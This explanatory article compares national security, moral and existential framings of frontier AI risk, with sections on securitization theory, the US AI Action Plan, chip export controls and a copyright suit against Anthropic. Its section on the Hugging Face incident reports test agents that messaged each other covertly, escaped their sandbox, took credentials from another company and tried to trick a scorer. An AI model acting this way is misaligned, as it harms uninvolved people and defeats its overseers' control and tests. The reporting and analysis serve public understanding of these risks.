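# National security, moral and existential framings of frontier AI risk

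## What a framing is, and one incident read in three ways

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Most are currently large language models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. These models write text and software, and can work through long tasks on a computer as "agents". People who argue about the risks of such systems judge them by at least three standards: whether they help a state against its rivals and attackers, whether companies and governments build and use them justly, and whether the systems could escape human control. Two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about what to do because they start from different standards, usually called framings.

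### What a framing does

Framing has a loose everyday sense and a tighter scholarly one, which comes from the political communication scholar Robert Entman. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, criticised the casual use of the term across the social sciences and set out what he thought its uses had in common. To frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable in a text in order to promote a particular reading. A full framing defines a problem, names a cause, passes a moral judgement and suggests a remedy. Entman's example was the cold war frame in American news about foreign affairs, which treated civil wars abroad as the problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and proposed American support for the other side. A text may include only one or two of the four elements and leave the reader to supply the rest.

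What a framing leaves out matters as much as what it includes. Entman illustrated this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and choose between two programmes to fight it. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72 percent chose the certain option. Kahneman and Tversky then described the same programmes by how many people would die. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent chose the certain option when it was described this way, although the expected number of survivors is 200 in every case.

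The experiment also shows how a framing differs from a factual claim. "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" are both true of the same programme, so nobody can refute one by proving the other. Evidence can show that a factual claim is false, whereas a framing goes wrong by emphasising unimportant facts or omitting important ones. A framing still depends on factual claims. Presenting AI as a danger to human survival requires it to be at least fairly plausible that AI systems could one day resist correction. If that turned out to be impossible, the proposed remedy would serve no purpose.

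A framing is also distinct from the interest of the person who uses it, because people with quite different motives can share one framing. The two are easy to confuse, and Entman called the frame in a news text "the imprint of power" because it shows which actors and interests competed to dominate the story. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay on the website of the security technologist Bruce Schneier, sorts the public debate into "doomsayers", "reformers" and "warriors". Its title comes close to treating every framing as a cover for whoever profits from it, but its text says that some of the warriors have genuine national security concerns while others are after money. A speaker's interest is a good reason to check the speaker's facts harder, but it can't settle whether the framing fits, since a company that gains from a fearsome reputation may really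 have built something dangerous.

### Securitization

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, describes how political actors turn issues into security issues through speech, a process it calls securitization. An actor tells an audience that something valuable faces a threat to its survival, and that ordinary procedure is too slow to save it. If the audience agrees, the actor gains permission for measures that normal politics would refuse, such as secrecy or emergency powers. Buzan and his colleagues also found securitization outside military affairs. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) lists the other sectors as environmental, economic, societal and political.

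The review article *‘Securitization’ revisited* quotes the book's condition that "the issue is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such". It also reports that critics find this the weakest part of the theory, because Buzan and his colleagues never specified what counts as acceptance. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for instance, the British prime minister Tony Blair failed to win over the public but won a vote in Parliament, so whether he had securitized Iraq depends on which of them was the audience.

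In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) stress that an issue is securitized when people have been persuaded to see it as a security threat, whatever the true size of the danger. They applied the theory to 25 American texts and statements about AI from government bodies, technical experts and the press, and found two kinds of official talk about security. Some texts named an adversary and called for urgent action, while others treated AI as a source of risks for regulators to manage. A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, is one of the adversarial texts and mentions China 696 times. "Militarization" made up 10.67 percent of the report's codings and 1.60 percent of those for President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, while "regulation" made up 3.34 percent for the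 report and 20.32 percent for the order. The sample is small and the coding involves judgement, but chance wording is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

Many of the scientists' statements in the sample presented humanity as what needed protection, while the commission's report presented the United States that way. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call this humanity-wide framing macrosecuritization. The national and humanity-wide framings can reinforce each other. If the US government makes companies guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that China cannot copy them, the weights also become harder for criminals to steal. The two framings conflict when governments care most about beating a rival, because a race rewards states for taking less care.

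The word "existential" is easy to misread because its meaning varies by field. In securitization theory, an "existential threat" endangers the survival of whatever the speaker wants to protect, which may be a single state or a way of life. In arguments about AI, the word nearly always refers to threats to humanity as a whole.

### Three framings of frontier AI

E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, an introduction for students, suggests asking three questions about any security claim: security for whom, from what, and by whom. These questions, along with a few others, distinguish the national security, moral and existential framings of frontier AI.

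| | National security framing | Moral framing | Existential framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is at risk? | A state, its citizens and its infrastructure | People whose work, rights or lives AI affects | Humanity, including later generations |
| From what? | Rival states, criminals and terrorists with capable AI | The conduct of those who build, sell or use AI | AI systems that people can no longer correct or stop |
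| By which standard? | Power and safety relative to rivals and attackers | What developers, users and governments owe to those people | The chance of extinction or of a permanent loss of control |
| Over what time? | As long as the rivalry lasts, with most attention on the next few years | Now, including harm already done | From the coming years onwards, with no second try |
| Who should decide? | Governments, above all their defence and intelligence agencies | Courts, legislatures and the people affected | Governments acting together, with scientific advice |
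| Which remedy? | Faster development at home, export controls, stronger defences | Consent, payment, legal limits on use, compensation | Safety research, outside inspection, a slower pace or a halt |

The entries describe typical cases, and many people depart from them. The row on time is the least settled because people who expect recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research better) expect the existential danger much sooner than others do.

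The columns also overlap. Security and survival are moral concerns too, because a government defends its citizens partly out of a duty to protect them, and human extinction would be, among other things, a terrible wrong to everyone alive. On Entman's account, every full framing includes a moral judgement. The moral framing differs by starting from what somebody owes to particular people, and someone using it would still find fault if the country were safe and the species in no danger. At the time of the British government's AI safety summit in 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris deliberately used the vocabulary of the existential framing to make a claim about justice. In a speech that CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* quotes, she described an old man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?"

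*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) divides the debate differently. It compares existential-risk proponents, accelerationists (who want AI developed as fast as possible) and critical scholars of present harms, using one manifesto for each. It treats geopolitical advantage as one of the accelerationists' arguments against regulation. This division works well for the question of whether to regulate at all, but less well for disputes in which a government invokes security to restrict a company, of which there were several in 2026.

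### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the public facts come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on 26 August. METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Two of its staff and one person from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

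OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some of the safeguards in its customers' versions to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to leave each other messages. Some of the tasks may have had no solution, since OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. The agents also found a way onto the internet and from there into Hugging Face, where they obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.

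According to a summary of the investigation by Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The most common reason in their written reasoning was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. OpenAI says the effort was pointless even for this purpose, because the agents were worried about a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make. Some agents saw what the others were doing and declined to take part.

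People at OpenAI had seen early signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent use a message board and gain internet access against the rules. In early July, after an outage, engineers rebuilt the affected service without understanding what the messages meant, and testing resumed. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an attack. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

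### The three readings, and the sceptics

OpenAI first read the incident as a cyber threat. Its statement of 21 July announced a "security incident" (OpenAI, 2026), and Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’* quotes the company as calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident" and saying it wanted to help defenders understand what models can now do. Hugging Face saw it in much the same way. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agent Went Rogue, Broke Out of Testing Sandbox* reports that Hugging Face likened the attack to the "agentic attacker" that security specialists had long expected. On this reading, the problem is that software can now attack networks at great speed, and the remedy is quicker defence and tighter control over who gets such models. No hostile state took part in the July incident, but it matters to the national security framing because others might do the same thing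 on purpose. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable ability soon.

By 26 August OpenAI had added a second reading. It called the incident a "warning shot", evidence that agents could take "dangerous actions that no human directed", and wrote of a level of capability that could allow real loss of control. This is a mild form of the existential framing, since nobody claims that July's agents endangered humanity. The worry is that no person chose the attack and the company responsible took days to discover it, even though these systems were much weaker than the ones it expects to build. This framing calls for remedies beyond better security. OpenAI also promised closer monitoring of agents' reasoning and training that rewards an agent for stopping when a task is impossible, and it paused some of its training.

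The moral framing focuses on the fact that Hugging Face never agreed to take part in anybody's test. The case rests mainly on Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explainer website without much authority, says that humans who did this would have committed several felonies. That comparison puts the blame on the agents, but it makes more sense to blame OpenAI, because a company can owe care to others and pay for damage. Few people seem to hold this as their main reading, and Hugging Face has not pressed it. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw "no malicious intent". But lack of malice is a weak defence against a charge of carelessness, and users whose accounts the agents misused may be less forgiving than he is.

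Sceptics see nothing more dramatic than a badly configured test. "It's not gone rogue," the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. In his view, the agent did what its makers asked and cheated along the way. Several security specialists said similar things to the news site TechCrunch, as Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026) reports in Hungarian. One of them, Martin Boone, thought it looked like human error and said an isolated test should have no physical connection to the internet. Two long-standing critics of environmental doom develop the argument further in an essay for Breakthrough Journal. They argue that the agents had learned to cheat because training rewarded undetected cheating, and that OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, enormous computing budgets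 and a poorly secured enclosure. They still think that people could use AI to cause a catastrophe.

Some sceptics instead point to the companies' interests. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Hindustan Times that this was "primarily a public-relations story", in which a warning about dangerous technology doubles as an advertisement for powerful technology. An opinion piece in Dossier argues that strict safety rules would protect the leading companies from competitors. Both may be right about the incentives, but OpenAI's August account contains much that a publicist would leave out, especially the signs its staff had seen in May. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, goes further and denies that the agents were "cheating" or "hacking" in any real sense, since OpenAI had not properly restricted them. That is hard to reconcile with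 the record, because one agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and kept considering it.

### What evidence would separate the readings

These readings conflict less than they seem to. If OpenAI set up its test carelessly, the harm to Hugging Face is more clearly OpenAI's fault, so the sceptics' diagnosis strengthens the moral reading. Nor does it reduce the cyber threat, because the agents' skill was real however they got out. The real disagreement is between the sceptics and those who see lost control, over whether the agents would have behaved this way in a well-run test.

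Some of OpenAI's findings favour the sceptics. When it reran the evaluation with the instructions and controls that surround its public product, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. It also concluded that its existing monitoring, had it been running, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But the agents had begun passing unauthorised messages during training in May, weeks before the July tests, and did so more often over the course of one training run. A leaky test enclosure in July cannot explain that. The best explanation is probably that the agents learned the behaviour in training and weak isolation let it reach another company. Whether this counts as lost control then depends on whether the repairs will hold for more capable systems, which nobody yet knows.

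According to The Decoder, METR's list of what a proper inquiry would need to establish includes whether the misbehaviour goes back to specific training runs, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes address the root causes. The August investigation could not answer all of these questions because OpenAI's agreement with the investigators covered the agents' behaviour over seven days in July and excluded the quality of the safeguards and the planned remedies. Greenblatt notes that the team also did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report, so the only evidence for the hundredfold reduction is OpenAI's statement.

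Different evidence matters for the other two readings. The cyber threat is as serious as OpenAI suggests if outsiders can mount similar attacks with models available to them and defenders with the same models fail to keep up. Thickstun points out that a model that finds weaknesses can also help repair them. The moral reading depends mainly on who at OpenAI knew what in May, and on what Hugging Face and its users lost.

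### How framings meet

Everyone in this dispute thinks companies should isolate such tests better. This is agreement, in which two framings support the same remedy for different reasons. In a simpler, invented case, a general and a safety researcher both back a law requiring AI companies to log every copy of a model. The general is worried about foreign spies, and the researcher about a system that copies itself where nobody can switch it off.

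Translation means restating a claim from one framing in the terms of another. Suppose a nurses' union objects that a hospital's AI system records patients without their consent. The health ministry ignores the complaint, so the union tells the defence ministry that a foreign power could steal the recordings. The second argument may get a quicker hearing, but the defence ministry can resolve the security concern by encrypting the recordings, even though the patients still haven't consented to them.

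In an override, one framing treats the other's claim as a consideration that its own may outweigh. For example, a border agency admits that its face-recognition system keeps detaining innocent travellers, but continues to use it because it also catches saboteurs. The agency may fully accept the moral claim, but it has decided that security counts for more.

Displacement, in which one framing draws attention away from another, needs no such decision. Suppose a newspaper has only one reporter on AI. Her editor moves her to a series on human extinction, and for six months nobody looks into the benefits office whose software is turning away disabled claimants, though nobody at the paper judged the claimants less important. Breakthrough Journal makes a similar charge about the Hugging Face incident, saying that stories of rogue agents have drawn time and attention away from the ways people might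 misuse AI. Researchers have tested in experiments whether talk of extinction has this effect on the public.

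## The American plan to win the AI race

On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published a national AI strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025). It states the national security framing plainly, opening with a quotation from President Trump, who calls it a "national security imperative" for the United States to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In the White House's announcement (2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable". Ford (2025) points out in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that the rival is China.

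### How the argument runs

The reasoning behind the plan has four steps:

1. AI will largely decide which states have military and economic power.
2. China is close enough behind to overtake the United States.
3. Any delay to American developers helps China.
4. Rules that slow American developers therefore endanger the country.

Even if delay helps China, the conclusion follows only if the lost time matters more than the danger the rule removes. A rule can slow development and still leave the country safer. Checking whether a model would help terrorists, for example, might take a month and be well worth the delay.

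*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article that attacks this reasoning, collects many examples of it. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters defended as necessary to win the race. It never became law. OpenAI warned the government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", in a submission that also asked for freedom to train on copyrighted works. Chinese leaders reason similarly. Abiri describes how Beijing dropped a proposal in 2023 to license all generative AI services in advance, although it kept security assessments and strict content rules.

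### What the plan recommends

The plan groups its recommendations to federal agencies under innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Most follow directly from its argument. It recommends that agencies find and remove federal rules that hinder AI, avoid sending AI funding to states with burdensome AI laws, and issue data centre permits faster. It also recommends that American companies sell allies complete packages of chips, models and software so that the allies don't turn to Chinese suppliers, and that the government enforce its chip export controls more strictly.

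Some of the plan's recommendations are safeguards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, would work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Institutions with federal research funding could buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and check their customers, and the government would enforce this rather than rely on voluntary promises. The plan also calls for research into how models work and how to control them, because armed forces can't safely depend on unpredictable systems.

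People can support these measures without worrying about human extinction. A pathogen that terrorists made with an AI system's help would kill Americans, and that is reason enough to screen DNA orders. People who do worry about extinction want the same screening and much of the same research. But the national security framing gives a stronger reason to test what an enemy could do with a model than to test what the model might do unprompted. The attack on Hugging Face, a year after the plan came out, made tests of unprompted behavior look more urgent to security officials too.

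### A model of racing

A common objection to the plan's reasoning is that racing makes everyone careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this worry.

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

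Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which are 1/n of the total. Teams keep cutting safety until these two effects balance, which happens at s = μ/(en), or choose complete safety when μ is at least en.

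With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose s = 0.5 and face a 50 percent risk of disaster, while five teams face an 80 percent risk. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60 percent for five. A larger μ also makes the race safer, because skill then matters more relative to cutting corners.

Knowing about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent, whether each team learns only its own capability or both teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, except when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

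Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging projects, all of which reduce either the enmity between teams or the number of teams. The plan's language increases enmity. If leaders on both sides tell their publics that the other side's victory would be intolerable, they add to the hostility that leads teams to cut back on safety.

### An invented example with two states

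This example uses invented numbers and simplifies the model to a single choice. Two states can each race or hold back. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth v, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. The chance of disaster is 2 percent if both hold back, 10 percent if one races, and 20 percent if both race. If there is no disaster, a state that races alone is sure to win, and two states that make the same choice are equally likely to win.

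If both hold back, for example, each state's expected value is 0.98 × (1 + v)/2. The table gives the first state's expected value in each case.

| First state | Second state | Chance of disaster | Value to first state at v = 0.2 | Value to first state at v = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 2% | 0.588 | 0.931 |
| Races | Holds back | 10% | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Holds back | Races | 10% | 0.180 | 0.810 |
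| Races | Races | 20% | 0.480 | 0.760 |

At v = 0.2, racing is the better choice whatever the other state does. A state that races gets 0.900 instead of 0.588 if its rival holds back, and 0.480 instead of 0.180 if its rival races. Both states therefore race and get 0.480 each, although they would have got 0.588 each if both had held back. At v = 0.9, holding back is better whatever the other state does, so neither state needs a treaty to make it hold back. Racing is always better below 0.80, and holding back is always better above about 0.84. Between those values, a state does best by doing the opposite of its rival.

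So two governments with the same estimates of the danger can reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how bad it would be to lose. In the national security framing, v is low. People who hold the existential framing can dispute the probabilities, but they would have to change them a lot. At v = 0.2, with a rival that holds back, the disaster risk from racing alone has to exceed 41 percent before restraint is the better choice. They have a stronger argument if they dispute v itself, because v places losing on a scale from disaster to victory. Someone who thinks extinction would be incomparably worse than a world led by China will put v close to 1, even if they would hate to live in that world.

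The two states may also assign different values to v. If one puts it at 0.9 and the other at 0.2, the first holds back, the second races, and the first loses. American hawks fear an outcome like this.

### Selling chips to China

People who accept all four steps of the argument have still disagreed about chip policy. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised processors, most of which come from the American company Nvidia. The United States began restricting exports of the best ones to China in 2022. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful chip from its older Hopper generation, to approved Chinese customers, but not the newer Blackwell chips. In January 2026 a Commerce Department rule replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions,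 which included independent testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China at half the number shipped to American customers. The government also charged a 25 percent tariff.

The case for selling chips to China was also about security. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials seem to have concluded that older American chips would weaken China's drive to make its own, while the ban on newer ones preserved the American lead. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Opponents thought the chips would strengthen China's AI laboratories and army. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that the government approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December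 2025 and May 2026. Some of the buyers were on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military backing.

Far fewer chips seem to have arrived, because Beijing had its own policy. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported in May that ten firms had American permission but held off after guidance from the Chinese government. In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Still, The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* puts Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China at $2.4 billion for the third quarter.

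Chinese companies had meanwhile been using better chips by renting them in other countries. In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against this, which took effect on 19 November. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to roughly 750 H200s. Exporters also need licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

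The administration was visibly divided over this. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Commerce Department took the odd step of announcing that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written its rule. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale read this as a sign of a split between agencies. A few days earlier, *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump had approved new curbs three times while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick held them up.

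On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, but gave no reason. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, soon said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", as PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman and self-described China hawk, expected the next Congress to tighten them further. Trump ruled out Blackwell sales on 29 November.

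The political dispute rests partly on the factual question of whether selling older chips does more to hold back China's chipmakers or to help its AI laboratories. The evidence points both ways. Beijing's reluctance to admit H200s suggests that it agrees with supporters of sales that American chips would hurt its own manufacturers. But the same reluctance means that sales can't create much dependence, because Beijing can refuse them. Opponents can point to Chinese laboratories' efforts to use Blackwell chips abroad, which would hardly have been necessary if computing power weren't scarce. Martin Lau, the president of the Chinese company Tencent, said that the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. On balance the evidence favours the opponents, at least for the next few years. The effect on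 China's chip industry will take longer to show.

### Checking the premises

Most of Abiri's evidence on how close China is comes from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 percent in January 2024 and by 1.7 percent in February 2025. The gap on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 to 0.3 percentage points over 2024. Some of that narrowing is an artefact, because scores bunch together when the best models answer nearly every question correctly. The figures also end in early 2025, so they can't show who was ahead in late 2026.

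It is unclear whether China could keep up with the United States in AI without American hardware. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that their developers had trained them on banned Blackwell chips. If that is right, China stayed close partly by using American hardware, and tighter export controls could widen the gap again.

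Administration officials have not settled on one view of how far the US leads China in AI. The plan is urgent only if China is close behind. Yet Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett played down the leak of older chips as the "short-term closing of a big advantage the US has", according to The Straits Times' *US to tighten controls if chips reached China*. Both can be true if the lead is large but easy to lose. Still, officials seem to describe the lead as larger or smaller depending on the policy they are discussing.

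The word "race" also implies a finish line, and Armstrong and colleagues assume one in their model, where the first team to build the AI wins everything. But most of what the plan describes is a continuing rivalry over market share, data centres and military uses of AI, in which a state that is behind one year can catch up the next. Abiri argues that AI knowledge spreads too fast for a lead to last, because companies publish models, researchers change jobs and costs fall. He cites a 280-fold drop in the cost of running a model of a given ability between November 2022 and October 2024.

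The race might have a finish line if recursive self-improvement let the leader pull away for good. Losing would then be much worse, so v would be low and the case for racing stronger. But a system that improves itself faster than people can follow is also the kind most likely to escape control, so anyone who justifies racing this way has to accept a higher chance of disaster. Some strategists doubt that a leader would get that far, because they expect rivals to threaten sabotage.

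Abiri's evidence on whether regulation slows the leader is weaker than he suggests. He reports that IBM cut the time it took to clear outside data by 58 percent after adopting common standards for recording where data comes from, and that a British scheme for testing financial products under supervision reduced approval times by 40 percent. But IBM adopted the standards because they were useful, so its experience is little evidence about rules that a company would rather avoid, and the British scheme was faster than ordinary approval, not faster than having no approval process. He also cites American drug regulation, where the median review fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. This shows that governments can make regulation quicker, but ten months would still be a very long time in AI.

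His Chinese example is more telling. The Chinese company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months in 2023 while regulators assessed it. China regulates AI too, so an American rule doesn't automatically give it an advantage, but the example also shows that regulation can delay a product. Abiri concedes that badly designed rules cause harmful delay, and gives the example of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform that followed the 2008 financial crisis, which added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs. The evidence supports the modest claim that how much a rule burdens companies depends on its design.

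### Abiri's critique and a reply

Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that national security is the right standard, and argues that deregulation fails to meet it. He calls the policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that a country should win first and deal with the risks afterwards. He says this makes sense only if a lead lasts, if rules cost enough time to matter, and if winning adds more security than careless development takes away, and he rejects all three assumptions. In the near term, he argues, deregulation makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier. Later it spreads the knowledge needed for biological weapons, and in the long run it pushes states to deploy systems that nobody can control. Because every state reasons the same way, all of them end up less safe, and he concludes that they can win only by refusing to race.

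The best reply is that this advice suits two states that can act together, but not a state that can't trust its rival. In the invented example at v = 0.2, a state whose rival is racing gets 0.180 if it holds back and 0.480 if it races. Abiri shows that both would gain from restraint, but that gives neither a reason to hold back first. A lead also doesn't have to last for years to be useful. A few months with the best cyber model might be enough for a government to find and repair the weaknesses in its power grid before a rival can exploit them. Abiri accepts that the sacrifice might be rational if a year's lead brought decisive benefits.

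A defender of the plan can also argue that Abiri is attacking a more extreme position than the plan takes. Abiri lists DNA order screening and model evaluation among the safeguards that deregulation dismantles, but the plan recommends strengthening both. His critique applies better to Cruz's speeches and the attempted ban on state laws.

The reply works best for safeguards that take a lot of time. If the government made every developer wait six months before releasing a model, the value of the rule would depend heavily on what China did. An understanding between the two governments, which opened a dialogue on AI in 2026, would then be very valuable. But screening DNA orders takes AI developers almost no time, and it protects Americans whether or not China does the same.

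## Bartz v. Anthropic and what is owed to authors

When OpenAI warned the US government about China, it also asked for freedom to train on copyrighted works. The novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson had already sued Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot, in August 2024 for training on their books without asking. Their suit is a clear case of the moral framing because it concerns what a company owes to particular people.

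### How a book becomes training data

*Order on Fair Use* (2025), by Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how Anthropic acquired pirated books. In early 2021 Ben Mann, one of the company's founders, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million more copies from the pirate site Library Genesis (LibGen), and in July 2022 Anthropic added at least two million from another pirate collection. The company knew the copies were pirated, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog".

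In 2024 Anthropic began buying print books instead, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic put both the pirated and the scanned files in a central library that it meant to keep forever, including any books it never used to train a model.

Training then involved further copying:

1. Engineers selected books from the library and made a working copy of each.
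2. They cleaned the copies by removing page numbers, headers and other text of little value.
3. They converted the cleaned text into tokens, which are numbers that stand for short runs of characters, and copied the tokens again and again during training.
4. The finished model contained "compressed" copies of the books. The authors claimed this, and Alsup assumed for the sake of his ruling that they were right.

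Judge Vince Chhabria describes how models are trained in the same court's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), which decided a similar suit against Meta. Training removes a word from a piece of text, has the model predict it, and adjusts the model according to whether the prediction was right. After billions or trillions of repetitions, the model has a detailed statistical picture of how people use words together.

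A model may still memorise some passages. Anthropic therefore put filtering software between the model and its users, and the authors never alleged that Claude had given anyone an infringing copy of their books. In the Meta case, experts for both sides tried to make Meta's Llama models reproduce the plaintiffs' books, but never got more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any one book.

### Four moral claims and the replies to them

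The authors make at least four claims, which rest on different grounds. One is about consent. Nobody asked Bartz whether her novels could be used to build a machine that writes, and some authors would refuse at any price. Defenders of the companies answer that authors never had this kind of control, since a novelist can't forbid a rival to study her dialogue. They add that a model also learns patterns from books rather than republishing them. Alsup thought it "unthinkable" to charge people each time they drew on a book they remembered.

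Chhabria was less persuaded by the argument about patterns. He pointed out that people express their ideas through word choice, word order and syntax, so a model that learns these is learning from the writer's creative work. Authors have always accepted that people will learn from their writing, but people forget most of what they read and can't be duplicated and rented out to millions of customers. Accepting human readers therefore doesn't imply accepting models, though this difference matters more to the ethics than to the law. Still, a single novel has only a slight effect on a model trained on millions of texts, which makes the claim to a veto weaker than it would be for, say, a film adaptation.

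The case for paying authors begins with what their books were worth to Anthropic. The company had concluded that books were the cheapest way to build a first-rate model, and Claude was bringing in over a billion dollars a year by the time of Alsup's ruling. Without books, Anthropic would have had to pay staff writers to produce good prose and engineers to improve bad prose, work that other people had already done.

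The public benefits from language models, and several of the authors who sued Meta testified that they used them for recipes, translations, research and tax advice. That benefit is a reason to allow the training, but it doesn't show that the training should be free. Hospitals benefit the public too, and they pay for their drugs. Chhabria called it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings for copyright holders would stop the technology, given that Meta expected at least $460 billion in revenue from generative AI over ten years. A developer that loses on fair use can usually continue by buying a licence.

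A better answer is that nobody can get permission from millions of copyright holders. Meta tried for a while. Its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, but the company found that individual authors usually held the necessary rights, that no organisation could license them collectively, and that only one publisher would name a price. The difficulty was real, but it wasn't Meta's only reason for giving up, which it did after checking that LibGen already contained most of the books that certain publishers could license. Anthropic barely tried. The man it hired to obtain books sent publishers "an email or two" and let the conversations lapse.

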